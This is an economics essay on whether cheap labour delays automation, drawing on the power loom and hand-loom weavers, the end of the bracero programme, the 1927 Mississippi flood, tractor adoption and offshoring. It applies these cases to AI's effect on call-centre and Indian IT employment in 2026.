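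Allen thinks even this may be too short. Horrocks's successors improved the loom by using it, and without high wages to make a slow loom profitable, perhaps nobody would have paid for that work. On this view, high wages created the power loom, which then destroyed the livelihoods of the workers who had earned them. This fits with Cunningham's account. As weavers' pay sank to a labourer's level and below, a loom had to be faster to be worth buying, so low pay could slow the power loom's spread. The model doesn't measure this slowing directly, since it uses prices from before 1815.

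Irish linen provides a separate test of whether low wages delayed the power loom. Power looms could weave linen with small modifications, yet in the 1840s, when they were rapidly replacing cotton hand-looms in Britain, weavers in Ulster still made linen by hand for about a shilling a day. Death and emigration during the Famine then reduced the number of workers, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers started installing power looms for the coarser cloth. Allen quotes an 1862 writer who attributed the change to rising wages. Power looms had also sped up, from about 100 picks a minute in 1836 to 200 by 1860, so higher wages may not be the only reason. But Ulster traded so closely with Britain that it is implausible that manufacturers delayed because they didn't know about the machine.

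### Other reasons to keep the hand-loom

Low pay can't explain every hand-loom that survived, because the early power looms were also poor machines. They kept running when a thread broke, and one factory near Glasgow with all the latest improvements lost money for years. Chapman quotes an 1819 paper according to which it was still doubtful whether the labour saved was worth the cost of the machinery and the power to drive it.

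In 1840 it was doubtful whether a power loom could ever weave goods that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. Doubling a shawl weaver's pay would probably not have brought in a machine, but it might have for other goods. An investigator whom Cunningham quotes wrote in 1839 that power looms could make many fabrics that hand weavers kept only because their wages were so low. Striped and checked cotton for export was one example in the west of Scotland, where Irish immigrants were crowding into the trade.

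An official report of 1840, again in Cunningham, describes manufacturers who used power looms even though they cost slightly more than hand weaving, because the looms let them promise a delivery date. Employers of cottage weavers might wait two or three weeks longer than expected for the last of the cloth. They also lost yarn, because weavers who couldn't live on their pay sold some of it. Each pay cut therefore saved the employer less than it appeared to, because poorer weavers stole more yarn.

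Weavers stayed in the trade at these wages partly because many of them hated factory discipline. But most had little choice. In the mid-1820s about 60,000 of the 150,000 people in east Lancashire were hand-loom weavers, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, so there can't have been many other jobs nearby. The new weaving factories mainly hired women and children. Poverty also made it harder to leave. Chapman mentions weavers who could not spare a few days to learn different work, or 20 shillings to refit their looms, which was more than three weeks' pay in 1830.

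### The argument in modern economics

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) builds the same mechanism into a model of a whole economy, where innovation can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages the creation of new tasks. The economy can therefore settle into steady growth in which both kinds of innovation continue and people keep a share of the work.

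However, if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy ends up automating every task. How much cheap labour slows AI deployment depends almost entirely on whether this exception applies. Falling wages slow automation for as long as they can keep pace with the falling cost of machines, and the cost of computing has been falling for a long time.

The weavers' history also suggests that wages can fall decades before new kinds of work become common. Weavers' pay had fallen by more than half by 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new kinds of work, for example on the railways, only began to matter in the 1830s and were not widespread until after about 1850, by which time a weaver who was 30 in 1820 would have been 60.

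Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, accept that falling wages discourage automation but argue that firms still automate more than is good for their combined profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker has less to spend, which reduces the industry's sales, but the firm bears only part of this loss, or a tenth of it in an industry of ten equal firms.

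In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30. Displaced workers make up 30 per cent of their lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. Replacing one worker saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, so some automation is good for the firms as a group. If the wage falls to $40 while AI still costs $30, the saving is $10 and the lost sales are $14, so the firms together lose $4 each time one of them automates a job. But if there are two firms, the one that automates saves $10 and bears only $7 of the lost sales, so both automate.

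Lower wages do a little to limit excessive automation. At a wage of $32, the saving is only $2 and the lost sales are about $11, so automation pays for an individual firm only if at least six firms share the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that falling wages raise this threshold for excessive automation without removing the problem. The threshold rises without limit as the wage approaches the cost of AI, but they call this a "Pyrrhic resolution" because by then the people who still have jobs earn little more than the AI costs.

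This is a good reply to the claim that flexible wages make automation harmless. It is less useful for judging how long cheap workers can hold AI off, because the model keeps wages above the cost of AI, so a worker can never undercut the machine as the weavers did. Within that limit, falling wages still slow automation a lot in the model. Among many competing firms, a wage cut from $100 to $65 halves the saving from each job and, unless automating everything still pays, halves the share of tasks that firms automate.

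The lost-sales argument also matters less where workers don't buy what they make. Cotton goods were 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16, so poor weavers were a small part of the market for cloth. Similarly, an American company that replaces call-centre staff in Manila will lose hardly any sales when those workers cut their spending.

### How far wages can fall

Falling wages can keep employers from adopting a machine only until wages reach a floor, because workers need enough to live on and will leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

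The weavers came very close to the first limit. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce figures for a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, that could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs hardly changed, so the amount left for food and clothing fell from nearly 47 shillings to less than 8, which left little room for further wage cuts. Meanwhile, power looms kept getting faster.

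Pay can drop below what people need if somebody else makes up the difference. Chapman describes districts where only relief funds prevented famine. In England the poor rates, a local tax, also supported weavers, and some of those who paid the tax were themselves weavers with small farms. Relief was necessary, but it also let manufacturers buy hand weaving for less than it cost to keep the weavers alive. A legal minimum wage, which the manufacturer John Fielden wanted for the weavers, would instead have helped those who kept their work and made the power loom worth buying sooner.

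The second limit became more important as other jobs appeared. Hickson thought in 1840 that the young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. The old men stayed, with failing sight and barely the strength to throw the shuttle. Between 1833 and 1850 cotton factories added 123,000 workers while hand weaving lost 173,000. Some of the final decline was therefore probably due to weavers or their children finding better work, and not only to cheaper machines. The cause made little difference to manufacturers who relied on cheap hand labour, because the supply was running out either way.

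The floor also limits how long falling wages can delay AI deployment. Weavers' pay fell from 240 to 75 pence, a factor of 3.2, or about 1.7 halvings. By the delay formula, a wage cut of that size delays deployment by about 20 extra months if the cost of AI halves every 12 months, and by about 10 if it halves every 6.

Even that assumes wages fall soon enough to matter, but the weavers' pay took 24 years to fall that far. Between 1806 and 1820, when it fell fastest, it halved about every 11 years. Suppose AI costs eight times as much as a worker and its cost halves every year. If the worker's wage falls as fast as the weavers' did in those years, AI will match it in about 40 months, instead of 36 if the wage stays the same.

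Faster wage cuts would keep workers in their jobs longer, until pay could fall no further. But the workers whom low pay protects most from automation can least afford a cut. A call-centre worker in Manila who earns $243 a month would have about $76 after a cut as large as the weavers'.

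## What farms and factories did when the supply of cheap labour changed

Hand-loom weavers' pay fell while the power loom was improving, which makes it hard to tell how much each affected the other. Economists can test the effect of cheap labour better when some employers gain or lose cheap workers for a reason unrelated to the machine. They can then compare those employers with similar ones whose workforce did not change. The best cases come from American farming, where a change in immigration policy and a flood each took low-paid workers away from some places but not others.

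### The end of the bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, the *bracero* programme let American farmers hire Mexican seasonal workers on contracts that usually lasted from six weeks to six months. Almost half a million workers came each year at its height in the 1950s. The US government ended the programme on 31 December 1964, expecting American farm workers to get more jobs and better pay once the Mexican workers had gone.

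Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, checked whether they did. The researchers used government archives to work out how many braceros each state had employed, then compared the states before and after 1964. Braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers in the six most exposed states and 3 to 4 per cent in a second group. A third group had employed none.

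American farm workers made no measurable gains in pay or employment. After 1964, pay rose at about the same rate in the states most exposed to the loss of braceros as in those with few braceros, and it rose faster in the states that had never had any. The number of American seasonal workers in the most exposed states did not rise relative to other states either. Illegal immigration doesn't seem to have filled the gap, since the Border Patrol caught hardly any more Mexicans in the next few years than before.

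Clemens and colleagues used standard estimates for American farming to calculate how much wages should have risen in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the seasonal workforce. The predicted rise was about 12 per cent if farmers kept the same equipment, methods and crops, and about 3 per cent if they only bought more equipment of the kind they already used. The wage data were statistically inconsistent with both predictions.

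The proposed explanation is that many farms could choose between two methods. Suppose harvesting by hand and by machine cost about the same, so some farms use one and some the other. If labour becomes scarce and wages start to rise, more farms switch to machines until wages return to their earlier level, with fewer people working in the fields. When the two methods cost about the same, then, a small change in the cost of labour can move a large amount of work to machines.

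What farmers did depended on whether a machine was available for their crop:

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labour, 1964 | Machine available in 1964 | Output afterwards, relative to less exposed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 26% | Harvester, little used | Small, short fall |
| Cotton | 4% | Harvester, widely used | Small, short fall |
| Sugar beets | 20% | Thinning and weeding machines, on about 40% of farms | Larger, longer fall |
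| Lettuce | 55% | None comparable | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32% | None comparable | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19% | None comparable | Large, lasting fall |

Tomato growers employed more braceros than growers of any other crop. A harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used it while they could still hire braceros. California's growers switched to it very quickly once the bracero programme ended. There was no similar jump in adoption in Ohio, where growers had employed almost no braceros.

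Lettuce growers had no machine to switch to. They packed the crop with more machinery and cut it less selectively, but mostly the exposed states grew less of it. Losing cheap workers therefore led to automation only where a usable machine already existed. Better-paid Americans did not take over the work in either case, at least not in numbers large enough to show up in the data.

The wage result is firmer than the explanation for it. Yearly figures on tomato harvesters cover only two states, and those on beet machines stop in 1965. Growers also had plenty of warning, since the government had made braceros more expensive from March 1962 and their number had already fallen from about 460,000 in 1956 to about 180,000 in 1964. Machines might also have helped to end the programme. By 1964 they were picking 78 per cent of the main type of cotton, so cotton growers may have had less reason to defend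 the programme. This is less of a concern for tomatoes, because the harvester spread after the braceros had left.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters there relied on Black labourers and sharecroppers, who were paid little and had limited freedom to leave. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but local planters largely controlled them. Guards beat people who tried to get away, and planters could apply to have "their" workers sent back. Many Black families still left for Chicago and other northern cities.

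Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties flooded in 1927 with dry ones in the same state that had looked similar before the flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it did not recover in the following decades.

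Farms in the flooded counties then mechanised, but slowly. In 1930 the value of their machinery was still not clearly different from that in dry counties. By 1940 it had risen by 46 to 81 per cent relative to dry counties, depending on which other differences between the counties the estimate allows for. Tractors also spread faster, but from such a low base that by 1940 the flooded counties had gained only about four extra tractors per hundred farms.

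The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white people moved in as Black people left. Planters therefore lost cheap workers without facing a general shortage of people. Hornbeck and Naidu infer that labour became more expensive, but there are no county wage figures to confirm this.

Effects of the flood other than the loss of workers could explain the new machinery. The most obvious is that farmers had to replace what the water had destroyed. But replacement would have caused a burst of buying straight after the flood and then a return to normal, whereas the gap in machinery kept widening. The number of mules and horses also recovered, so the first tractors weren't just replacing drowned animals. Hornbeck and Naidu repeated the comparison along other large southern rivers that had no such flood and found no similar change. The figures for the 1950s and 1960s are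 less convincing because much else was happening in the South by then.

California's tomato growers switched within a few years, while the Mississippi planters took more than a decade, perhaps partly because they could mechanise only some of the work. Tractors could plough and plant, but a practical cotton-picking machine did not arrive until the 1940s. Planters who needed people for the autumn harvest often hired them for the whole year, so having them plough in spring cost little extra. A machine for one task saves little if the employer has to keep the workers for another. Firms could face the same problem with AI if it handles routine claims but they still need their clerks for the difficult ones.

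### Factories with more low-skilled immigrants

Employers seem to automate less when cheap labour becomes more plentiful. Ethan Lewis, who also worked on the bracero study, found in a 2011 study that American factories added less automation machinery relative to their output in cities that had received more low-skilled immigrants. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) cites this result and the Mississippi one as evidence that places with relatively few low-skilled workers adopt more advanced technology.

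This evidence is weaker than evidence from a flood or a change in the law, because immigrants choose where to live and may have gone to cities whose factories had the least use for machines. However, Lewis found that factories in the different cities had started out with similar plans for automation, so this is probably not the main explanation. Because the study covers manufacturing, it makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to unusual features of farming, such as short harvests and crops that spoil.

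### Why farmers took so long to buy tractors

American farmers could buy tractors by the 1910s but bought most of them after 1940. This has puzzled economists, because tractors cost about the same in real terms in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. Many concluded that obstacles such as a lack of credit or farms that were too small had delayed adoption.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers had good reason to wait before buying tractors. Tractors were still improving, and horses, though they took more labour, were a sensible choice until wages rose. Real farm wages hardly changed in the 1910s and 1920s, halved in the early 1930s, and did not rise sharply until the 1940s, when they doubled.

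To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely, and choose the most profitable mix each year. They left out every obstacle that earlier studies had blamed for the slow spread of tractors. When they fed in the actual wages, prices and interest rates, the model reproduced the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers. It also tracked reasonably well the fall in horses and mules, from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Jones used horses as an example of workers that a machine replaced suddenly. On this account, the change was sudden partly because the pay of the people who worked with horses was rising.

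The model shows that low wages and improving tractors could by themselves explain the delay, but not that they caused it. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, gives a different explanation. Early tractors were low and had wheels a fixed distance apart, so they couldn't drive through growing corn or cotton without crushing it. A 1922 study cited by Gross found that they could do 77 per cent of the field work for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, and five or six could run the entire farm without one, so he had little reason to buy one.

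International Harvester began selling a tractor that could do both kinds of work in 1925. Tractors spread mainly through the wheat states in the 1920s, then through the corn states in the 1930s. That timing supports Gross's explanation, because farm wages halved at the start of the 1930s, which should have discouraged farmers from buying tractors. The wage explanation works better for the 1940s, when general-purpose tractors were common and pay doubled. Low wages probably delayed tractors, but only on farms where a tractor could do the job, so even a doubling of farm wages would not have led a corn farmer to buy one in 1920.

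### Did the loss of workers lead to new inventions?

San used the end of the bracero programme to test whether scarce labour leads people to invent new machines as well as adopt existing ones. San collected 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985 and searched their text to match each patent to one of 16 crops. San then compared crops that had relied heavily on foreign workers, such as lettuce, with crops that had hardly used them, such as tobacco.

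After the bracero programme ended, inventors applied for about 3.3 per cent more patents a year on a crop for every percentage point of its 1964 seasonal labour that had been foreign. A typical gap between crops was 16 points, which corresponds to 71 per cent more patents, or about three extra a year for a crop that had been getting four. Patents for crops with few braceros hardly changed, so inventors do not seem to have simply switched from those crops to the ones that had relied on braceros.

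San also found that the increase was largest for harvesting, which took about half of all labour hours. There was no clear increase for soil preparation, which took about 15 per cent. This is what one would expect if inventors were trying to save labour.

The number of patents peaked only three or four years after the braceros left. That is fast for new inventions, and San thinks some were nearly ready and the shortage gave their inventors a "nudge". But patenting stayed higher for at least 15 years, and a backlog of nearly finished ideas would have run out well before then.

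The study covers only 16 crops, and those with many braceros might have been about to attract more inventors anyway. San tried to rule this out by predicting each crop's reliance on Mexican workers from how far it grew from the border, and found a somewhat larger effect. A more serious limitation is that a patented invention may not lead to a working machine. Lettuce relied on braceros more than any other crop in the study, and its output in the exposed states stayed low for years despite the extra inventive effort.

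Neither group of landowners gained from losing cheap labour. San found a lasting fall in farmland values in the counties most exposed to the end of the programme. In the flooded Mississippi counties, Hornbeck and Naidu found no immediate rise in land values to suggest that planters expected to gain from mechanising. Employers had not mechanised earlier because hiring workers was more profitable. The findings count against the idea that cheap labour had merely made them lazy and that losing it pushed them into something better.

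### How far this applies to AI

If a machine exists and keeps getting cheaper, low pay can delay its adoption only until it reaches the break-even point. But if low pay also discourages people from developing the machine, its cost may never fall that far. The delay formula, t = h × log₂(r), covers only adoption because it treats the halving time h as fixed. An effect on invention would make h longer.

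San (2020), in an earlier draft of *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, models how cheap labour can keep a machine from being developed. An inventor pays once to develop a machine and then earns a profit on each one sold. Employers won't pay more for the machine than the wages it saves, so low wages limit its price. If the total profit at that price doesn't cover the development cost, nobody develops the machine.

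Suppose a harvester costs $12,000 to make and does work for which growers pay $20,000. An inventor who can sell 500 of them earns up to $4 million, enough to cover a development cost of $3 million. If cheaper workers would do the same work for $15,000, the inventor can earn at most $1.5 million, and the harvester never gets built. Cheap labour therefore delays the machine for longer than the break-even rule suggests, because the harvester would cost less to make than the workers cost to hire.

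A tomato harvester is useful only for tomatoes, and most American tomatoes grew in California, where many of the braceros worked. Its inventor had no better-paying market to turn to, whereas AI developers can sell to countries where wages are higher. Suppose that a system costs $1 a task to run, and that people do 100 million suitable tasks a year in each of two countries, at $20 a task in the first and $2 in the second. The developer could earn up to $1.9 billion a year above running costs in the first country and $100 million in the second. The high-wage country would pay for nearly all the development, so losing the second market would change very little.

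The developer can then profit in the low-wage country at any price above $1, unless it has to charge everyone the same price. In that case, it would earn far more by charging $20 and leaving the low-wage country to human workers than by charging $2 everywhere. The $20 price is unlikely to last, because a competing developer could offer the same service for less.

For general AI models, the effect on invention is therefore probably small. Even if losing low-wage markets stretched the time AI's cost takes to halve from 12 months to 13, AI would match the cost of workers who are now an eighth as expensive in 39 months instead of 36.

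The effect could be larger for the work of fitting a general model to a particular job. Such work can take a long time even when the market is large, as it did with the tractor. Corn covered about as much American farmland as the small grains did, yet in 1921 International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the general-purpose tractor. The project survived only on money that the company's president had set aside. Gross argues that firms tend to invest too little in making a technology more general, because much of the benefit goes to companies that make the equipment used with it.

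Using AI for a job may require connecting a model to an insurer's old records or testing it in a language with few speakers. If the clerks who do the work now are poorly paid, adapting the model may not be worth the expense. Low pay seems most likely to delay development as well as adoption where this kind of adaptation is needed, though better general models should reduce the amount required. Robots that pick a particular fruit are even more like the tomato harvester, since much of the hardware has to suit the crop.

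Cheap labour can also encourage invention. San contrasts the tomato harvester, which replaces workers, with a new fertiliser, which lets the same workers produce more. In standard growth models, a larger workforce means more customers for inventions like the fertiliser. AI software that helps call-centre staff answer questions faster might therefore have its biggest market in countries with many call-centre workers. San's patent data come from farming, where new technology may save more labour than it does elsewhere, so the balance between the two kinds of invention could be different in offices.

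San's one direct conclusion about AI is that if it lowers wages, there is less reason to develop more of it. This extends Marx's argument about displaced workers from adopting technology to inventing it. The effect could be large if AI lowered pay across the whole economy. But developers earn the most from replacing or assisting expensive workers, so lower pay in call centres would barely discourage them unless the pay of programmers and lawyers fell too.

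## Offshoring as a rival to automation in factories and call centres

A manufacturer or a telephone company can often move its work to a country where labour is cheaper, which California's tomato growers could not do with their fields when the bracero programme ended. It can therefore choose between a domestic worker, a worker in a poorer country and a machine. Offshoring delays automation wherever a machine costs less than the domestic worker but still more than the foreign one.

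### What distance costs

Hiring foreign workers saves a firm less than their wages suggest, because work is harder to manage from far away. In the model in *Offshoring and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2015), a firm pays a one-off sum to set up production abroad. Each unit then takes τ (tau) times as much labour as it would at home, because people in different places have to spend time coordinating.

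In their estimates, τ is 1.5, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They put urban Chinese pay in 2000 at 16 per cent of low-skilled American pay, after adjusting for local prices. A product that needs one hour of American labour would then need an hour and a half of Chinese labour, at 24 per cent of the American cost. The wage ratio r is therefore about 4.2 instead of 6.25. If a machine has just matched the American worker and its cost halves every 12 months, it will match the Chinese worker in 25 months instead of 32. (At market exchange rates, which matter more to an American firm, Chinese pay was lower still and the delay would be longer.)

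The set-up cost affects the choice in a different way. Suppose an electronics firm is about to launch a music player that costs $20 a unit to assemble at home. Assembly abroad would cost $8 a unit, including freight and the extra labour, but setting up the line would cost $3 million. A machine would do the job for $4 a unit but cost $5 million to develop and install.

| Units the firm expects to sell | Domestic workers | Offshore workers | Machine |
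|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $4.0m | $4.6m | $5.8m |
| 400,000 | $8.0m | $6.2m | $6.6m |
| 800,000 | $16.0m | $9.4m | $8.2m |

The machine is the firm's cheapest choice for runs above about 310,000 units if offshoring is impossible, but only above 500,000 if the firm can offshore.

The gap widens once the firm has built the foreign line. The firm can't recover the $3 million it spent, so the machine's savings of $4 a unit must now cover its full $5 million cost, which takes another 1.25 million units. A firm that moved abroad early may therefore keep using people long after a new competitor would choose machines.

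A call centre should be easier than a factory to move abroad or back, because it ships no goods and needs much less equipment. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes large American companies such as AT&T and Wells Fargo, which employ over 30,000 call-centre workers and hold down costs by sending some calls abroad and handing others to staff at home. AI gives such companies another way to handle calls.

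### How offshoring changes what people invent

Cheap foreign labour might also affect which machines get built. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of Apple's iPod, which was mostly assembled in lower-wage countries. With American labour costs, some versions of the iPod might not have been worth launching, and Apple would have needed fewer engineers and designers. Or Apple might have designed the iPod to need less of the expensive unskilled labour at home.

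Their model turns these two possibilities into opposing effects on invention:

- Offshoring makes goods that need unskilled labour cheaper. Goods that need skilled labour become more valuable by comparison, so inventors have more reason to help skilled workers produce more.
- Offshoring also gives tools for unskilled workers a larger market, because workers in the poorer country can now use them. Inventors then have more reason to make such tools.

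When firms have moved little work abroad, foreign wages are very low, so each further move cuts costs a lot, and inventors favour tools for skilled workers. As more work moves, foreign wages rise and the savings shrink. Eventually the larger market for tools that unskilled workers use matters more than the savings, and inventors turn to making those tools.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that offshoring and innovation are substitutes in the short run and complements in the long run. In their model, if offshoring suddenly gets cheaper, firms put their money into moving existing products abroad. The rush of investment raises interest rates, which makes invention unprofitable, so it stops for a while. Invention resumes as the best opportunities to move work run out, and the economy ends up growing faster than before.

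This supports the idea that offshoring can delay new technology, but it is indirect evidence about automation, because every invention in the model makes some group of workers more productive and none replaces a worker. The pause also comes from economy-wide interest rates, which moving call centres abroad is unlikely to affect enough to slow AI research.

Evidence from Europe fits the long-run half of the conclusion. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, whose work the 2015 paper cites, found that the surge of Chinese imports from the late 1990s encouraged European industries to invest more in information technology, so cheap foreign labour and new technology advanced together. But while Chinese competition may force an industry to modernise, a firm that has moved its own production to China is in a different position because it has already cut its costs.

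Offshoring also raises pay in the countries that receive the work, which reduces its cost advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated a fall in offshoring costs large enough to raise the volume of American trade by 20 per cent, roughly the increase between 2000 and 2008. In the simulation, Chinese pay rose from 16 to 21 per cent of unskilled American pay. By the delay formula, a machine whose cost halved every year would then break even about five months sooner. The actual rise in Chinese pay was more than twice as large as the simulated one.

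### Why the call-centre figures disagree

Call centres are the best current test of whether offshore workers can delay the adoption of AI, because firms can move the work easily, the pay gap is wide, and Brookings estimates that 86 per cent of customer service tasks have high potential for automation. So far, people who have studied the employment figures have reached opposite conclusions.

*The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in August that call-centre employment in the Philippines had risen every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, citing figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. In October, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen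 year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and had never done so before in records that start in 2009.

Slok's figure of 2 million looks too high for call centres alone. He took it from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which counted about 1.9 million workers in the whole outsourcing industry in 2025, including software and other IT services. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives 1.68 million for contact centres and business process work, about 60,000 more than the year before. That figure probably also includes some office work that involves no phone calls.

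The remaining disagreement is mostly about location. The United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 by early 2026, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner reported in July that Jamaica had lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years (*20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026).

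| Where | Who is counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Call-centre workers | December 2023 to 2026 | Down 5.3% |
| United States | Customer service representatives | 2023 to early 2026 | Down 3.7% |
| Philippines | Contact-centre and business process workers | 2025 | Up about 4%, to 1.68 million |
| Philippines | Whole outsourcing industry | 2025 | Up about 4%, to 1.9 million |
| Jamaica | Outsourcing workers | Two years to mid-2026 | Down a third, to about 40,000 |

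These figures can all be right, because a rise in the Philippines could have coincided with a larger fall elsewhere. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, whereas Revelio Labs found the steepest fall in the latest quarter.

Revelio Labs also found that the decline began in high-income countries. The break-even rule predicts this, since AI should undercut the most expensive workers first. But the decline would also have begun there if American firms were simply sending more calls to Manila, so its starting point doesn't show that AI caused it.

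Better evidence comes from call-centre employment within the middle-income countries, which moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. If firms had only been moving calls from rich countries to poorer ones, call-centre employment in the poorer ones should have done better. AI is a natural explanation, though the comparison can't rule out other changes specific to call centres.

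AI may not be to blame for every job lost in offshore outsourcing. In Jamaica, the head of the outsourcing association attributed the industry's decline to low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. An industry body has some reason to prefer these explanations. But low productivity raises the cost of each result even when wages are low, so offshore workers can lose jobs to people in other countries as well as to machines.

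### Growth in the Philippines is slowing

The Philippine count may miss some job losses. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that companies there rarely announce layoffs. The law lets them put workers on "floating status" instead, suspending their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Workers have accused the American outsourcing company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 call-centre staff. Even if all of them had lost their jobs, the loss would be small beside 60,000 new jobs, but nobody has a full count.

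Official targets have fallen more clearly. In 2022 the industry association expected 2.5 million jobs by 2028, and in July 2026 it cut this to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. In the Straits Times column, the economist JC Punongbayan treats the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target. Reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, but the industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025.

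Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives the association's two scenarios for 2028, with revenue of $50.5 billion and 2.14 million workers in the better case, and $43.3 billion and 1.85 million workers in the worse one. Revenue per worker is between $23,000 and $24,000 in both, about a tenth more than in 2025. The association therefore assumes much the same gain in output per worker either way, and thinks growth or decline depends on how much work foreign clients send.

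Slok expects companies to send more work offshore. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes each call cheaper to handle, companies may serve more customers and open more channels. *Where will call center workers go* argues instead that there is a more or less fixed "lump of calls to answer".

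Suppose AI helps each agent handle 15 per cent more queries. The labour cost of a query then falls by 13 per cent, and employment holds steady only if the number of queries rises by 15 per cent. That could happen for a service that clients have rationed because of its cost, such as telephone advice in a small language. It seems less likely for lost passwords and late parcels, because cheaper help doesn't cause more of these problems. Slok's paradox also protects jobs only while people remain part of each call. If AI handled the extra calls alone, employment could fall even if the number of calls doubled.

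Slok also points out that unemployment has been falling in India and the Philippines. This is weak evidence about call centres, since a national unemployment rate also depends on farming, construction and other sectors.

### Hiring at the Indian IT firms

Outsourced office and software work provides a second test, with better-paid workers. India's five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). The largest, Tata Consultancy Services, added 4,458 in the last three months of that period and ended it with 598,056 employees (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). CitriniResearch's scenario, in which these firms lose contracts at a growing rate through 2027, has therefore not shown up in their total employment.

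By contrast, the staffing firm Xpheno's count for 2026 shows a fall of about 3 per cent in IT and engineering staff at major Indian technology companies, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The figure of 16,055 covers all employees of five firms over six months, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict. Either way, the change is a few per cent at most.

Prices and revenue have changed more than employment. BNP Paribas India, in a November report covered by IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026), found that clients were demanding a share of the time that AI saves, which was shrinking the firms' older business. BNP Paribas expected the firms' revenue, excluding acquisitions, to fall in the current financial year.

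Something similar happened to the hand-loom weavers, whose rate per piece of cloth fell faster than their weekly earnings because they wove more. If AI lets each programmer complete more projects, an Indian firm can lower the price of each one without cutting anyone's pay. This makes the firm a stronger competitor to full automation than its wages alone would suggest. But it can't keep this up indefinitely while its revenue falls and its payroll grows.

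Nasscom, India's IT industry association, no longer treats low wages as a lasting defence against AI. In its November report, described in Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), Nasscom expects a 12-to-18-month "reset" in which AI narrows the industry's labour-cost advantage and some clients take work back in-house. Routine software maintenance and call centres are under the most pressure, but Nasscom also expects new work from small businesses that could not previously afford custom software.

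A client that takes work back in-house may be replacing cheap labour abroad with a combination of AI and expensive labour at home, a form of automation that offshore employment figures can hide. If AI lets three people in Chicago do what 20 did in Bangalore, the client may prefer the Chicago team because wages are now a small part of the bill and distance is still a nuisance.

### Will AI cost more than an offshore agent?

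Gartner forecasts that AI will cost more than $3 per resolved query by 2030, which is the most direct claim that offshore workers will stay competitive. It attributes this cost to more expensive data centres, the end of subsidised prices and harder queries. Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan concluded that full automation would be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

On Rogelberg's pay figures, a Filipino agent who works 160 hours a month earns about $1.50 to $12 an hour, so a ten-minute query costs roughly 25 cents to $2 in wages. The same query now costs about $3 in wages if an American on average pay handles it, which is about what Gartner predicts AI will cost per query in 2030.

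Full costs are higher, because agents wait between calls and outsourcing firms have to cover rent and make a profit. The LessWrong essay estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and only "pennies" when an AI agent does. The AI figure is a loose estimate of future costs and doesn't appear to include the staff who keep the system running. If AI now costs, say, 30 cents a query, Gartner's forecast implies a tenfold rise in about four years.

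Those staff are one reason to take Gartner seriously. For *As AI Costs Rise, Value of "Labor Savings" Erodes*, Ammachchi (2026) interviewed executives who found that AI needed constant maintenance, and that companies tended to leave this out when they compared the cost of AI with wages. Miki Furman, the chief technology officer of an outsourcing firm, said that "on some workflows" AI now cost more than the labour it was supposed to save. Furman's firm sells human labour in Jamaica, Colombia and elsewhere. None of the executives gave a cost per query.

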